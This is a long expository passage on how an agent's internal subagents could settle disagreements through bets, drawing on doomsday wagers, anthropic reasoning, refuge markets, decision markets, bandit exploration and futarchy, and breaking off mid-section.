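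Weight gained late is still useful if similar decisions keep coming up. Suppose the city faces a new, unrelated fifty-year question each time the last one settles, that A and B always have credences of 0.60 and 0.35, and that the event always happens. The city will start building once A has more than 80% of the weight. A has 63% after one settlement, 75% after two and 83% after three, so the city first acts on A's view after 150 years. Running several unrelated bets at the same time would shorten the wait to fifty years, but no further.

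Bets on related questions may not even do that. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied how to learn which forecaster to trust when the wait for feedback keeps growing. In their example, forecasters predict one coin toss once, the next ten times, the next a hundred times, and so on, and they learn each result only after making all their predictions about it. The coin is fair, so the best forecast is always 0.5. A gambler who is always certain of heads does worse on average, but each new toss accounts for about nine tenths of all the predictions so far. One lucky toss therefore gives the gambler the better total score, one unlucky toss reverses this, and the lead keeps switching forever.

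Their remedy is to compare forecasters only on a sequence of predictions, each made after the forecaster has learned the result of the one before. This method eventually finds an optimal forecaster if there is one, but it discards nearly all the evidence. In the coin example, the first five tosses involve 11,111 predictions, of which at most five count. Garrabrant and colleagues give limits on how long the method can take, but say that calling these limits "weak" is an understatement.

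The city could make the gambler's mistake by scoring a hundred forecasts about a hundred harbours as separate bets when they all depend on the same ocean. It can avoid this by asking each subagent for one joint probability for all hundred outcomes. But if the harbours always rise and fall together, the hundred settlements will then shift no more weight between the subagents than one would.

### Selling the position early

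Page and Clemen acknowledge that their model has only two dates, while real traders can change their positions at any time. At 5% interest, two people who plan to sell after two years need a gap of only about 0.10 between their forecasts, however distant the event. But these must be forecasts of the price in two years, so the buyer needs a reason to expect that somebody will pay more by then.

Dow and Gorton (1993), in *Arbitrage Chains*, modelled traders who have private information about a distant event but can't hold their positions until it happens. Such a trader buys on good news only if later traders are likely to push the price up before it's time to sell. Information about the event therefore stays out of the price until the event is close enough for traders to act on it.

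Between subagents with fixed priors, a price changes early only if evidence comes in. Let E be the event that the sea rises by a metre within fifty years, and let o be the observation that it rises by at least ten centimetres in the first ten. If both occur, the ratio of A's weight to B's changes by a factor of

[P_A(o)/P_B(o)] × [P_A(E | o)/P_B(E | o)]

where P_A(E | o) is the probability A gives to E if o occurs. The agent can apply the first bracket in year ten. The second depends on the subagents' views of the distant event given o, and it has to wait until year fifty.

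How much early evidence helps therefore depends on where the disagreement lies. The table shows two ways A could have arrived at 0.60 and B at 0.35. In both, A and B start with equal weights, and then o occurs.

| | They disagree about the first decade | They disagree about what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of o | A 0.8, B 0.3 | both 0.5 |
| Probability of E if o occurs | both 0.7 | A 0.9, B 0.5 |
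| Probability of E if o doesn't occur | both 0.2 | A 0.3, B 0.2 |
| Credence in E at the start | A 0.60, B 0.35 | A 0.60, B 0.35 |
| Credence in E after o | both 0.7 | A 0.9, B 0.5 |
| Weight after o | A 0.73, B 0.27 | both 0.5 |

If the disagreement is about the first decade, ten years are enough to settle it. A gains weight, both subagents now have a credence of 0.7, and the city will build the wall if it still can, whatever the weights are. When the subagents disagree about what happens after that decade, the gap between their credences grows from 0.25 to 0.40 and the weights stay the same. A would build the wall and B wouldn't, so the city still has to choose between them using its original weights.

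A could profit from resale even then, but only by luck. The observation raises the average credence in E from 0.475 to 0.70, so a bet on E that A made at the start has become more valuable. If both subagents had made full Kelly bets on E and the agent revalued them in year ten, A's share would rise to 0.56. If o hadn't occurred, the same revaluation would have cut A's share to 0.44, and both subagents thought the two outcomes equally likely. A bet on E that the subagents close out in year ten amounts to a bet on o. Kelly bettors who planned to close it out then would see no advantage in making it if they agreed about o. If they disagreed about o, they would bet, and closing out would leave them with exactly the weights in the table, 0.73 and 0.27.

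For early evidence, Tetlock and co-authors recommend clusters of short-run indicators that experts expect to correlate strongly with the long-run outcome. These can improve each subagent's forecast of the outcome, and forecasters who do well on them might also deserve more trust about the long run. But an indicator can be highly relevant to E and still move no weight, like o in the right-hand column of the table. To move weight before the distant event, the agent has to find an indicator that A and B give different probabilities.

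## Can a bet on catastrophe pay the side that was right?

Suppose subagent A thinks there is a 5% chance each year of a catastrophe that would destroy the agent, and subagent B thinks the chance is 0.5%. Their bet settles every year, instead of after fifty years like the one on sea level. But only B can ever collect, because if the catastrophe happened, there would be no agent left for A to influence.

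People who bet money on the end of the world have the same problem. Their usual solution is for the optimist to pay first.

### Paying the pessimist in advance

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. If biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date, Caplan wins. If Yudkowsky is right, he will have had an extra $100 to spend and no debt to repay.

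Garett Jones had already described such a contract in Econlib in 2012, calling it an "uninsurance policy" because the seller collects the premium now and pays out only if things turn out fine. Jones suggested that someone who receives $1 today should promise about $2 in twelve years with collateral, or perhaps $4 without it. In Jones's view, the main obstacle is whether the pessimist can be trusted to pay. Somebody who expects the world to end has little reason to save for a debt due afterwards. Collateral helps if the pessimist can keep using it, as with a house. But a pessimist who had to lock up $200 in cash to receive $100 would have less to spend than before.

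In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet on the same terms. Greg Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, again adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. If Caplan wins, the first bet earns him a real return of about 5.5% a year over 13 years, and the second about 20% a year over less than four. He therefore likes the second bet much better, but thinks pessimists should too, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

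Commenting on the first bet, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since the end of the world would cancel a mortgage too. This objection is largely right. Suppose Yudkowsky gives the world a probability s of surviving until 2030. Under the bet, he expects to repay s × $200. If he borrowed $100 at a real interest rate of r, he would expect to repay s × $100 × (1 + r)^13. The bet is cheaper than the loan if r is above 5.5%, whatever s is. The probability cancels on Caplan's side too, because a catastrophe would also wipe out any other investment he could have made. Caplan calls the bet "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

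The pessimist's credence does affect whether borrowing is worthwhile at all. If someone values a dollar equally now and in 2030, a loan whose balance doubles by then benefits them only if s is below 1/2. A person who puts the risk at 20% can therefore consistently turn down both the bet and the loan. Caplan remarks that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years, but this applies only to people who are very pessimistic.

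Accepting the bet doesn't reveal much either. Yudkowsky commented that it did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two large bets in 2016, and he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to help the world survive. Sumner suggested that the bet might be valuable because it got two prominent people to go on record.

If enough people expected a catastrophe, their borrowing would push up interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this kind of reasoning to look for expectations about AI in the bond market. They calculate that in a standard model, real interest rates would rise from 3% to 31% if people expected the economy to grow by 30% a year instead of 2%. At the end of 2022, the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%. A yearly risk of extinction would also raise the rate in such a model, because people save less for years they may not live to see. So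 a high rate alone would not show whether people expected rapid growth or extinction.

### Trading late influence for early influence

Subagents can borrow influence only from one another, not from a bank. Their credences therefore no longer cancel, and the ordinary rule for updating weights can work like a prepaid bet.

Each year of survival multiplies a subagent's weight by 1 − h, where h is the yearly risk it believes in. After t years, the factor is (1 − h)^t. The agent then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If A and B start with equal weights, A's share after 20 years is

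0.95^20/(0.95^20 + 0.995^20) = 0.358/(0.358 + 0.905) = 0.28

If the catastrophe came in the following year, the formula would raise A's share to 0.80, too late for A to use it.

Weight moves much more slowly when both risks are small. With yearly risks of 1% and 0.1%, the ratio of the weights shifts tenfold after about 254 years of survival. With risks of 0.1% and 0.01%, that takes about 2,560 years. An agent could easily face its most important decisions about a rare catastrophe with its starting weights almost unchanged.

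A may have good reason to accept this bet, even though it is certain to have less weight than it has now in every future in which the agent still exists. Suppose the alternative is a fixed split for 20 years, with 40% of the influence for A and 60% for B. If the weights instead start equal and shift with survival, A has more than 40% in each of the first nine years and less than 40% after that. Each subagent can average its yearly shares, counting each year in proportion to its chance of arriving. A's average share is 41.2% by A's estimates, and B's is 60.5% by B's estimates, so each does better than under the fixed split by its own estimates. A gets more influence in the years it is fairly confident of seeing, and B gets more in the later years, which B thinks are much more likely to arrive than A does.

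Early influence may also be worth more to A than $100 was to Yudkowsky, because A can use it to prevent the catastrophe. Suppose a safeguard is worth adopting only when the yearly risk is above 2%. At the start, the average of 5% and 0.5% is 2.75%, so the agent would adopt it. After 15 years without a catastrophe, A's weight has fallen to a third and the weighted average to 2%, so the agent wouldn't adopt a safeguard that only became available then.

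Survival can only reduce A's share, so A receives this advance only if the starting weights include it. If the agent starts with the 40–60 split and then lets A's share decline, A gives up later influence and gets nothing in return. Critch and Russell's theorem doesn't determine which starting weights would be fair.

### Does survival count as evidence?

B gains weight because the agent survived, but the agent could not have observed any other outcome. Some researchers conclude that survival is poor evidence about the risk. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, warn that any observer is bound to find that its own species has survived so far. If survival is poor evidence, a long safe record shouldn't reassure the agent much, and A shouldn't lose weight for having predicted disaster.

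Milan Ćirković made the argument more precise in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Suppose each period has a 1/2 chance of a catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, and humanity has a 1/10 chance of surviving it. The probability of a period without a catastrophe is then 0.5, and the probability of a period with a catastrophe that humanity survives is 0.05. Survivors will therefore find catastrophes in only about 0.05/0.55 = 1/11 of past periods, although the true rate is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom later gave the name "anthropic shadow" to the histories that nobody could have lived to observe.

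Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this calculation leaves out half the evidence. If eruptions were that common, humanity would probably have died out long ago, so its survival is evidence that they are rare. To see how the two effects combine, suppose A thinks P is 1/2, B thinks it is 1/11, and both accept that Q is 1/10. The record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption.

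| | Probability according to A | Probability according to B | Ratio of A's to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 1 to 281 |
| There is one eruption, given survival | 0.39 | 0.10 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 0.00054 | 0.039 | 1 to 72 |

The evidence as a whole favours B by 72 to 1, although someone looking only at the second row might conclude that the quiet record supports A. Thomas proves that, with a long enough record, the two effects cancel and the observed rate is a good estimate of the true rate.

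Thomas argues that it makes no difference whether an observer could have seen a fatal eruption, using the example of Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's history and faces no risk of extinction. Jill could have discovered that an eruption had ended life on Earth. She finds that none has, which is plainly evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same history has the same evidence about eruptions, so the two should reach the same conclusion.

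Thomas applies this reasoning to an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall of the natural risk of human extinction. They found that 200,000 years of human survival is about a million times as likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 100 million as it is if the risk is 7 in 100,000. They worried that observers might always find a long safe past because observers take a very long time to evolve. Thomas shows that allowing for this multiplies the probability of the evidence by the same constant for every level of risk, so the comparison doesn't change.

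Thomas's argument seems convincing, though it relies on a principle about when credences should match known chances, and Thomas acknowledges that philosophers dispute that principle. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay that also rejects the effect, calls its conclusion "extremely uncertain". A and B have a further reason to count survival as evidence. The puzzle arises when observers look back at a past that had to be safe for them to exist, but A and B already exist and are looking ahead. They give surviving the next 20 years probabilities of 0.36 and 0.90. If they agree now to let the outcome shift their weights, they don't need a theory of what survivors may infer.

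### Disasters beyond the range of the data

Besides the fact that it has survived, an agent usually has evidence from ordinary and moderately bad years, which might indicate how likely the worst years are. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows why this evidence may not be enough.

In Weitzman's main example, consumption growth after subtracting climate damage follows a normal distribution with a known average and an unknown standard deviation s. The prior for s is proportional to s^−k, so a larger k gives very large swings less prior probability. The agent predicts the next result from n observations. If it knew s, its probability for extreme results would fall off very quickly. Because it must estimate s, the probability density at a distance y from the average eventually falls only as fast as y^−(n + k). The prior contributes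 k to that exponent and the data contribute n, which is always finite.

Suppose A has k = 1 and B has k = 3. After 10 observations with a standard deviation of 1, A's density is 10 times B's for a result 10 standard deviations from the average, and about 900 times B's at 100 standard deviations. After 1,000 observations with the same standard deviation, they almost agree at 10 standard deviations, but A's density is still 11 times B's at 100. More data confine the disagreement to more extreme results but don't remove it, and the agent will rarely if ever observe a result extreme enough to settle what remains of it.

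By that stage both subagents consider such results extremely unlikely, so the disagreement matters only if the losses are large enough to offset their low probability, as they are in Weitzman's model. As consumption collapses, the value of one more unit of it grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of that unit is infinite. To get a finite answer, Weitzman has to limit how bad the loss of civilisation could be, and the answer then depends heavily on that limit. Nordhaus (2010) points out that the result holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. An agent that puts a firm limit on its losses can safely ignore the most remote disasters.

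Less remote catastrophes may still matter. Weitzman drew on 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, allowed for extra feedbacks, and assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain". They rested largely on judgement because nobody had observed a comparable change.

### Tickets to a refuge

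The economist Robin Hanson looked for an asset that people could trade now and would keep its value until as close to the end as possible. In *Refuge Markets*, he proposed tickets to a shelter, perhaps in a mine, stocked with food and power for years. Most of its residents would be experts in survival or in running the shelter, but 30 places would go to ticket holders. If people came to think a disaster more likely on a certain date, the price of a ticket for that date would rise, and its owner could sell at a profit and spend the money before the disaster.

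The price of a refuge ticket also depends on other things, such as interest rates and general wealth. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore paired each refuge with a resort that offers equally basic living conditions but little protection. The number of resort tickets people will trade for one refuge ticket then measures the danger. Traders could also buy tickets valid only if a government adopts some policy, such as a programme to cool the climate artificially. If refuge tickets trade for fewer resort tickets with the policy than without it, traders apparently expect the policy to reduce the danger.

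Turning this ratio into a probability requires an assumption about how much protection is worth. Suppose a refuge ticket costs three resort tickets. The chance of needing protection must then be worth two ordinary stays. If protection in a disaster is worth 1,000 ordinary stays, the implied chance of disaster is 0.2%. If it is worth 100,000, the chance is 0.002%. Comparing policies avoids some of this difficulty, but only if the refuge would be equally useful in a disaster under each policy. Hanson also lists the risks that ticket holders won't arrive in time or that the refuge won't let them in, and expects the scheme to need a subsidy. Ticket prices also give no information about a catastrophe that no refuge could withstand.

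Refuge tickets are mainly a way to find out what strangers believe, but subagents already know one another's credences. Their nearest equivalent is extra influence from when an alarm sounds until the disaster. The ordinary rule already provides this, but as with the early rise in sea level, only if A gave the alarm a higher probability than B did.

### Learning from near misses

Stuart Armstrong thinks collecting the winnings is the lesser problem. In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, Armstrong points out that traders who greatly overestimate the risk of a catastrophe gradually lose their money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until it happens, so the market corrects only overestimates. Armstrong suggests betting on near misses instead, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving a nuclear power, or accidents in nuclear plants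 and biology laboratories. People survive these events and they happen repeatedly, so traders who are too optimistic or too pessimistic both lose money.

How well this works depends on why A and B disagree. Let n now be the chance of a near miss in a given year, where a near miss is any event that could turn into the catastrophe, and let c be the chance that such an event does, so the yearly risk is n × c. The table shows two ways for A to arrive at 5% and B at 0.5%, with equal starting weights.

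| | They disagree about how often near misses happen | They disagree about how dangerous each one is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a near miss in a year (n) | A 0.5, B 0.05 | both 0.5 |
| Chance that it becomes a catastrophe (c) | both 0.1 | A 0.1, B 0.01 |
| A's weight after a year with a near miss | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| A's weight after a year without one | 0.34 | 0.50 |

In the first case, near misses let a pessimist who is right gain weight quickly while the agent is still alive to benefit, as Armstrong hoped. In the second, a near miss shifts weight towards the optimist, because the agent survived something that A considered more dangerous than B did. The near miss is evidence for B even if A regards it as a frightening warning.

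To get from near misses to the catastrophe, the subagents have to agree about c. For asteroids, they can work out most of c from geometry. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so an object passing at random within that distance has roughly a 1 in 3,600 chance of hitting the Earth, ignoring gravity. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) discusses the work of Gordon Woo, who recommends using near misses in this way to estimate the risk of events missing from the record. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.004 chance of hitting the Earth each year, a century of data has about a two in three chance of containing no impacts, but it may well contain some close passes.

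Researchers have no such geometry to link a diplomatic crisis to a nuclear war, so they usually break the path to disaster into steps and multiply the probabilities. Martin Hellman did this with four steps for a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Each step needs its own estimate, and the last steps have often never happened. Beard and colleagues cite two teams that used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic starting from research on modified influenza viruses. One team's estimate was over ten million times the other's. If two subagents disagreed by that much, agreeing on how often laboratories have accidents would do little to bring them closer.

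Another approach is to extrapolate from small disasters to large ones. Hanson (2007) notes in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a given death toll falls by a constant factor each time the toll doubles. If that chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the toll, about one in 89 disasters that kill at least a million people would kill at least eight billion. If it is inversely proportional to the toll itself, only one in 8,000 would. Bets on moderate disasters could gradually settle which fits better, but not whether the same law holds beyond the largest disaster anyone has survived, which is the only range where a disaster could destroy the agent.

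## What becomes of bets on actions that are not taken?

Each spring, a farmer chooses between a familiar seed and a new one that nobody has ever planted. Long experience shows that the familiar seed gives a good harvest 60% of the time. Subagent A gives the new seed a 0.9 probability of a good harvest, and subagent B gives it 0.2. They have equal weights, so their average credence is 0.55.

A and B can bet on the new seed only with a called-off bet, which returns the stakes if the farmer plants the familiar seed instead. If the farmer plants the new seed and the harvest is good, A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82. If the harvest is bad, it falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8) = 0.11. If the farmer plants the familiar seed, the weights stay at 0.5 whatever the harvest, because A and B agree about that seed. The farmer sees only one harvest a year, so bets on the other seed don't settle.

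A farmer who looks only one year ahead plants the familiar seed, since 0.55 is less than 0.6. The weights are the same the next spring, so the farmer makes the same choice again and never plants the new seed, even though one season with it would do much to settle the disagreement.

### Giving every action a chance

Decision markets treat unchosen actions in the same way. In Robin Hanson's original 1999 proposal, the market for each rejected action is void. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that this can reward lying. Suppose a company is choosing between solar and wind power, and the market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert says so, the company invests in wind, the solar market is void, and the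 expert earns nothing for the correction. If the expert gives the same estimate for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the expert thinks is the worse investment, and the expert can expect to gain 2/9 of a point under a standard scoring rule.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can guarantee an honest forecast if the forecast completely determines which action the company takes. Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market rewards honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken. If two experts disagree only about an action that has no chance of being taken, they expect the same payment for any given report, so no payment rule can give them a reason to report different beliefs.

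The company can meet this condition by choosing at random, with any odds that give every action some chance, and dividing each payment by the chosen action's probability. If an action has a 1% chance, the company multiplies payments for forecasts about it by 100 when it takes that action. On average, the experts then earn what they would have earned if the company had tested every action. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more points for the ones he or she is less likely to mark.

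If the company has only one expert, it can avoid randomising by asking for a recommendation and tying the expert's pay to the company's results. That can produce good advice, but it doesn't reveal how the rejected action would have turned out.

When an action has only a small chance of being taken, a bet on it can expose either the trader or the company running the market to a large loss. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) gives an example in which a trader moves the forecast for an action from 0.5 to 0.88. The trader could lose at most about 1.4 points if the company were certain to take that action, but about 143 points if the chance were 1%. Wang and Pfeiffer propose selling contracts instead, so that traders can't lose more than they paid. But each winning contract then pays 100 points, and the company could lose almost 200 on this one trade. The company must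 also take the unpopular action one time in a hundred, which may be acceptable if the action is building a disappointing wind farm, but not if it is building a bridge that is likely to collapse.

Subagents don't need the larger payments. They know one another's priors, so they can't misreport them, though a subagent might still steer the agent towards actions on which it expects to win. Larger payments would also do harm, because the ordinary update already gives a harvest its proper weight as evidence. Multiplying the score by 100 would count one harvest as a hundred identical ones, so a single lucky year would settle the disagreement.

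Subagents need the agent to try the action now and then. Two good harvests from the new seed would give A a lead of about 20 to 1. If the farmer had a 1% chance of planting that seed each spring, two trials would take 200 years on average.

A company can avoid choosing at random by scoring forecasters on something it will observe whatever it does. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes having experts forecast the company's own noisy signal about an action instead of the action's result. The company can then always choose the action that looks best. For A and B, a soil test might serve as this signal, but it would move weight between them only if they expected different results.

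### When a trial pays for itself

A farmer who thinks ahead may plant the new seed without randomising. Suppose two springs are left, and both subagents think the new seed has the same chance of success each year. Planting the familiar seed twice gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 good harvests on average.

Planting the new seed first gives 0.55 in the first year. If that harvest is good, the average credence in the new seed rises to 0.773 and the farmer plants it again. If it's bad, the credence falls to 0.28 and the farmer goes back to the familiar seed. The total is

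0.55 + 0.55 × 0.773 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 1.245

The trial loses 0.05 of a harvest in the first year and gains about twice that in the second. What the agent learns is useful for its next choice, so it doesn't have to value knowledge for its own sake.

This changes if a mistake is permanent. Suppose a failed crop of the new seed would poison the field, so that nothing grew there afterwards. Planting the new seed first would then give only 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.773 = 0.975, well below 1.2, and having more springs left would widen the gap. The disagreement would also last if the farmer had just one spring left, though it would then matter for only one choice. Disagreements about untried actions therefore persist mainly where the choice is one-off, irreversible or dangerous.

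Disagreements can also persist in safe, repeated choices if the agent is impatient. Suppose the farmer has endless springs but counts each year's harvest as worth 90% of the previous year's. Trying the new seed is still worthwhile at first. But even if A is right, the first harvest has a 10% chance of being bad, which would cut A's weight to 1/9. The farmer would then have to decide whether to try again.

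- If A is right, planting the new seed every year would gain 0.3 of a harvest a year, worth 3 harvests in total at this discount. Multiplied by A's weight, that is 0.33.
- If B is right, even one more trial loses 0.4 of a harvest. Multiplied by B's weight, that is 0.36.

The possible gain is too small, so the farmer gives up on the new seed for good and A's weight stays at 1/9. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, found the same problem for a seller choosing among a limited set of prices. A seller who follows the best policy may permanently stop experimenting before learning everything about how customers respond to those prices, because further experiments would cost more than they are expected to bring in.

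### Priors that forbid experiments

Some priors keep an agent from trying an action even once. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate and maximises its expected reward. They chose an arbitrary policy and gave the agent a prior that deters it from doing anything else. This prior puts most of its weight on the hypothesis that the world will behave normally while the agent follows the policy, but that rewards will be zero forever once it deviates.

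We can treat this hypothesis as subagent B and the agent's ordinary beliefs as subagent A. As long as the agent follows the policy, A and B make identical forecasts, so their weights don't change. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so if A's weight is just under 0.01, deviating has an expected value below 0.01 even if A is certain that it would bring the maximum reward every time. The agent therefore follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It may follow a bad policy forever while correctly predicting everything that happens to it.

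The weights don't have to be so lopsided. If A and B have equal weights, deviating is worth at most 0.5, so the agent has no reason to leave a policy with an expected reward of 0.6. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a gambler with several slot machines, and shows that such a prior can keep the gambler on any machine that pays something on average, however good the others are.

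A common remedy is to add deliberate exploration. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), methods such as Thompson sampling can ease AIXI's failures. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. A group of subagents can do the same by holding a lottery in which each one's chance of taking full control for a while equals its weight. With equal weights, A would soon take control and test B's warning.

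But B's warning may be correct. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examined agents that are guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent can't stop experimenting, because it can never rule out that a neglected option is the best one. They prove that if the agent can't get near-perfect rewards forever, any event it keeps having a real opportunity to cause will eventually either happen or become impossible for it to cause. When that event is its own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried.

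If each experiment carries a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 experiments and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. The guarantee of optimality does not protect the agent, because it only requires the agent to do as well as possible from its current situation. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap can still meet this standard.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more the agent expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of deferring falls to zero. This is a sensible way to settle a dispute about a bridge if somebody else knows how to cross it. But the agent isn't guaranteed to find a better route than the mentor's, and it has no mentor to ask about a choice that nobody has made before.

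### What a randomized trial leaves open

Suppose an action is safe enough to test and the agent runs the best possible experiment. A huge randomized trial finds that half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. Each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so the trial never shows both outcomes for the same person. Its results fit both of these descriptions:

| | The drug changes nothing | The drug decides everything |
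|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 50% | 0% |
| Recover only with the drug | 0% | 50% |
| Recover only without the drug | 0% | 50% |
| Don't recover either way | 50% | 0% |
| Recovery rate with the drug | 50% | 50% |
| Recovery rate without the drug | 50% | 50% |

The share of patients whom the drug saves could be anything from 0% to 50%. A larger trial wouldn't narrow this range, called the identified set. The trial shows how each potential outcome (a patient's result with the drug or without it) is distributed, but not how often each combination of the two occurs, which is their joint distribution.

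The difference between the two columns matters to a doctor who thinks it worse to harm a patient than to fail to save one, but not to an agent that cares only about the number of recoveries. In the first column, treating 100 patients makes no difference. In the second, it saves 50 people and kills 50 others, which is a net loss of 50 if a death caused by the drug counts twice as much as a death prevented.

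*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) defends preferences of this kind against the charge of incoherence. The critics' example is Russian roulette with two guns, where the player survives the first with probability 5/6 and the second with probability 6/7. If being saved by choosing the second gun counts for only half as much as being saved by choosing the first, the rule can recommend the first, which is absurd.

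Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who can release suspects or demand cash bail. About 83% of suspects would avoid rearrest if released, and about 86% would if required to post cash bail. Giving half weight to the rearrests that bail prevents seems less absurd here, because bail is coercive. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences are coherent when the judge ranks complete sets of potential outcomes, though they can look inconsistent to someone who considers only what actually happens.

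However, the judge's decision then depends on how often bail prevents a rearrest and how often it causes one, which no trial can measure. If a suspect's two potential outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of suspects and causes it for 12%. Half of 14 is less than 12, so the judge should release the suspect. If bail never causes a rearrest, it prevents rearrest for 2% of suspects, and the judge should demand bail. Two subagents could therefore agree on both rearrest rates, share the judge's values and still give opposite advice. Koch and colleagues show that this can't happen if the utility function is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome, because its expected value then depends only on the rates that a trial can reveal.

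### Do conditional prices measure an action's effect?

A government that can't run a trial might try to estimate a policy's effect from the prices of called-off bets. Hanson has long promoted futarchy, in which governments adopt the policies that such markets favour. In 2025, the blogger Dynomight argued that these prices reflect what tends to happen when a government adopts a policy, which may differ from what the policy causes. If boards usually fire chief executives when a company is in trouble, the prices of bets that depend on a firing will imply a low share price even if firing the executive would help.

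In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson works through two of Dynomight's examples and agrees that the prices mislead in both. The first has two coins, each with a contract that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. One is an ordinary coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The other is a trick coin that always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price when the market closes and refund everyone who bet on the other.

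A day before the close, the organisers will reveal which way the trick coin lands, so buying it carries little risk. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it, and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund. Its fair price is therefore close to $1 from the start, even though it is slightly the worse coin. When Bolton Bailey ran this experiment, traders bid the trick coin far above the ordinary one.

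By the time that market closed, the secret was out and the prices were right. The second example removes this comfort. Each day, there's a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and an equal chance that the organisers reveal the truth about the trick coin. Either event is equally likely to come first, so the trick coin's fair price U satisfies

U = 1/2 × 0.59 + 1/2 × (0.59 + 0.41 × U)

The last term is the refund if the coin turns out to be tails. This gives U = 0.74. If the market closes before the truth comes out, the organisers will flip the worse coin because its price is higher.

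Hanson replies that the bias arises only if new information arrives after traders set prices and before someone decides. Governments can avoid this by announcing when they will decide and letting people with inside information trade. If the timing is uncertain, they can hold a market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. In the coin example, traders would then no longer be betting on what the organisers might learn later.

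Some later critics still object because a market's decision can reveal what its traders know. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be strong, with national welfare at 100, or weak, with welfare at 60, and an expensive monument would lower welfare by 5 in either case. If the market approves monuments in 80% of strong years and 20% of weak ones, average welfare is 87 after approval and 68 after rejection. An honest forecast of welfare will therefore be higher conditional on approval than on rejection, even though the monument does harm.

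This argument is incomplete, because if prices always favoured the monument, the market would approve it every year and bets on rejection would never settle. Approval would no longer be a sign of a strong economy, but no trader could profit by correcting the price of bets on rejection. A forecast of 68 for welfare without the monument could remain uncorrected indefinitely, even though the right answer is 80.

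Deciding by coin toss 5% of the time hardly helps if all the bets count, because the two averages only move to 86 and 69. If only the bets on coin-toss decisions count, traders should arrive at the correct figures, 75 and 80. But approval and rejection each come up in half the tosses, so a bet on either result settles only one time in 40. Traders must tie up their money for that small chance of settlement, much as they do in a decision market that rarely takes an action.

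A single agent can meet Hanson's condition more easily than a government can. Its subagents share the same observations and know one another's priors, so if they set their odds just before the agent acts, they learn nothing new from its choice. The farmer can reasonably treat A's and B's odds as their opinions about what the new seed would do, although this doesn't settle their bet.

### Judging advice that nobody followed

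An observer could also set aside the individual bets and ask who generally knows more. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, June 2026) considers a government that makes decisions and an opposition that recommends alternatives. The public sees results only from the government's decisions.

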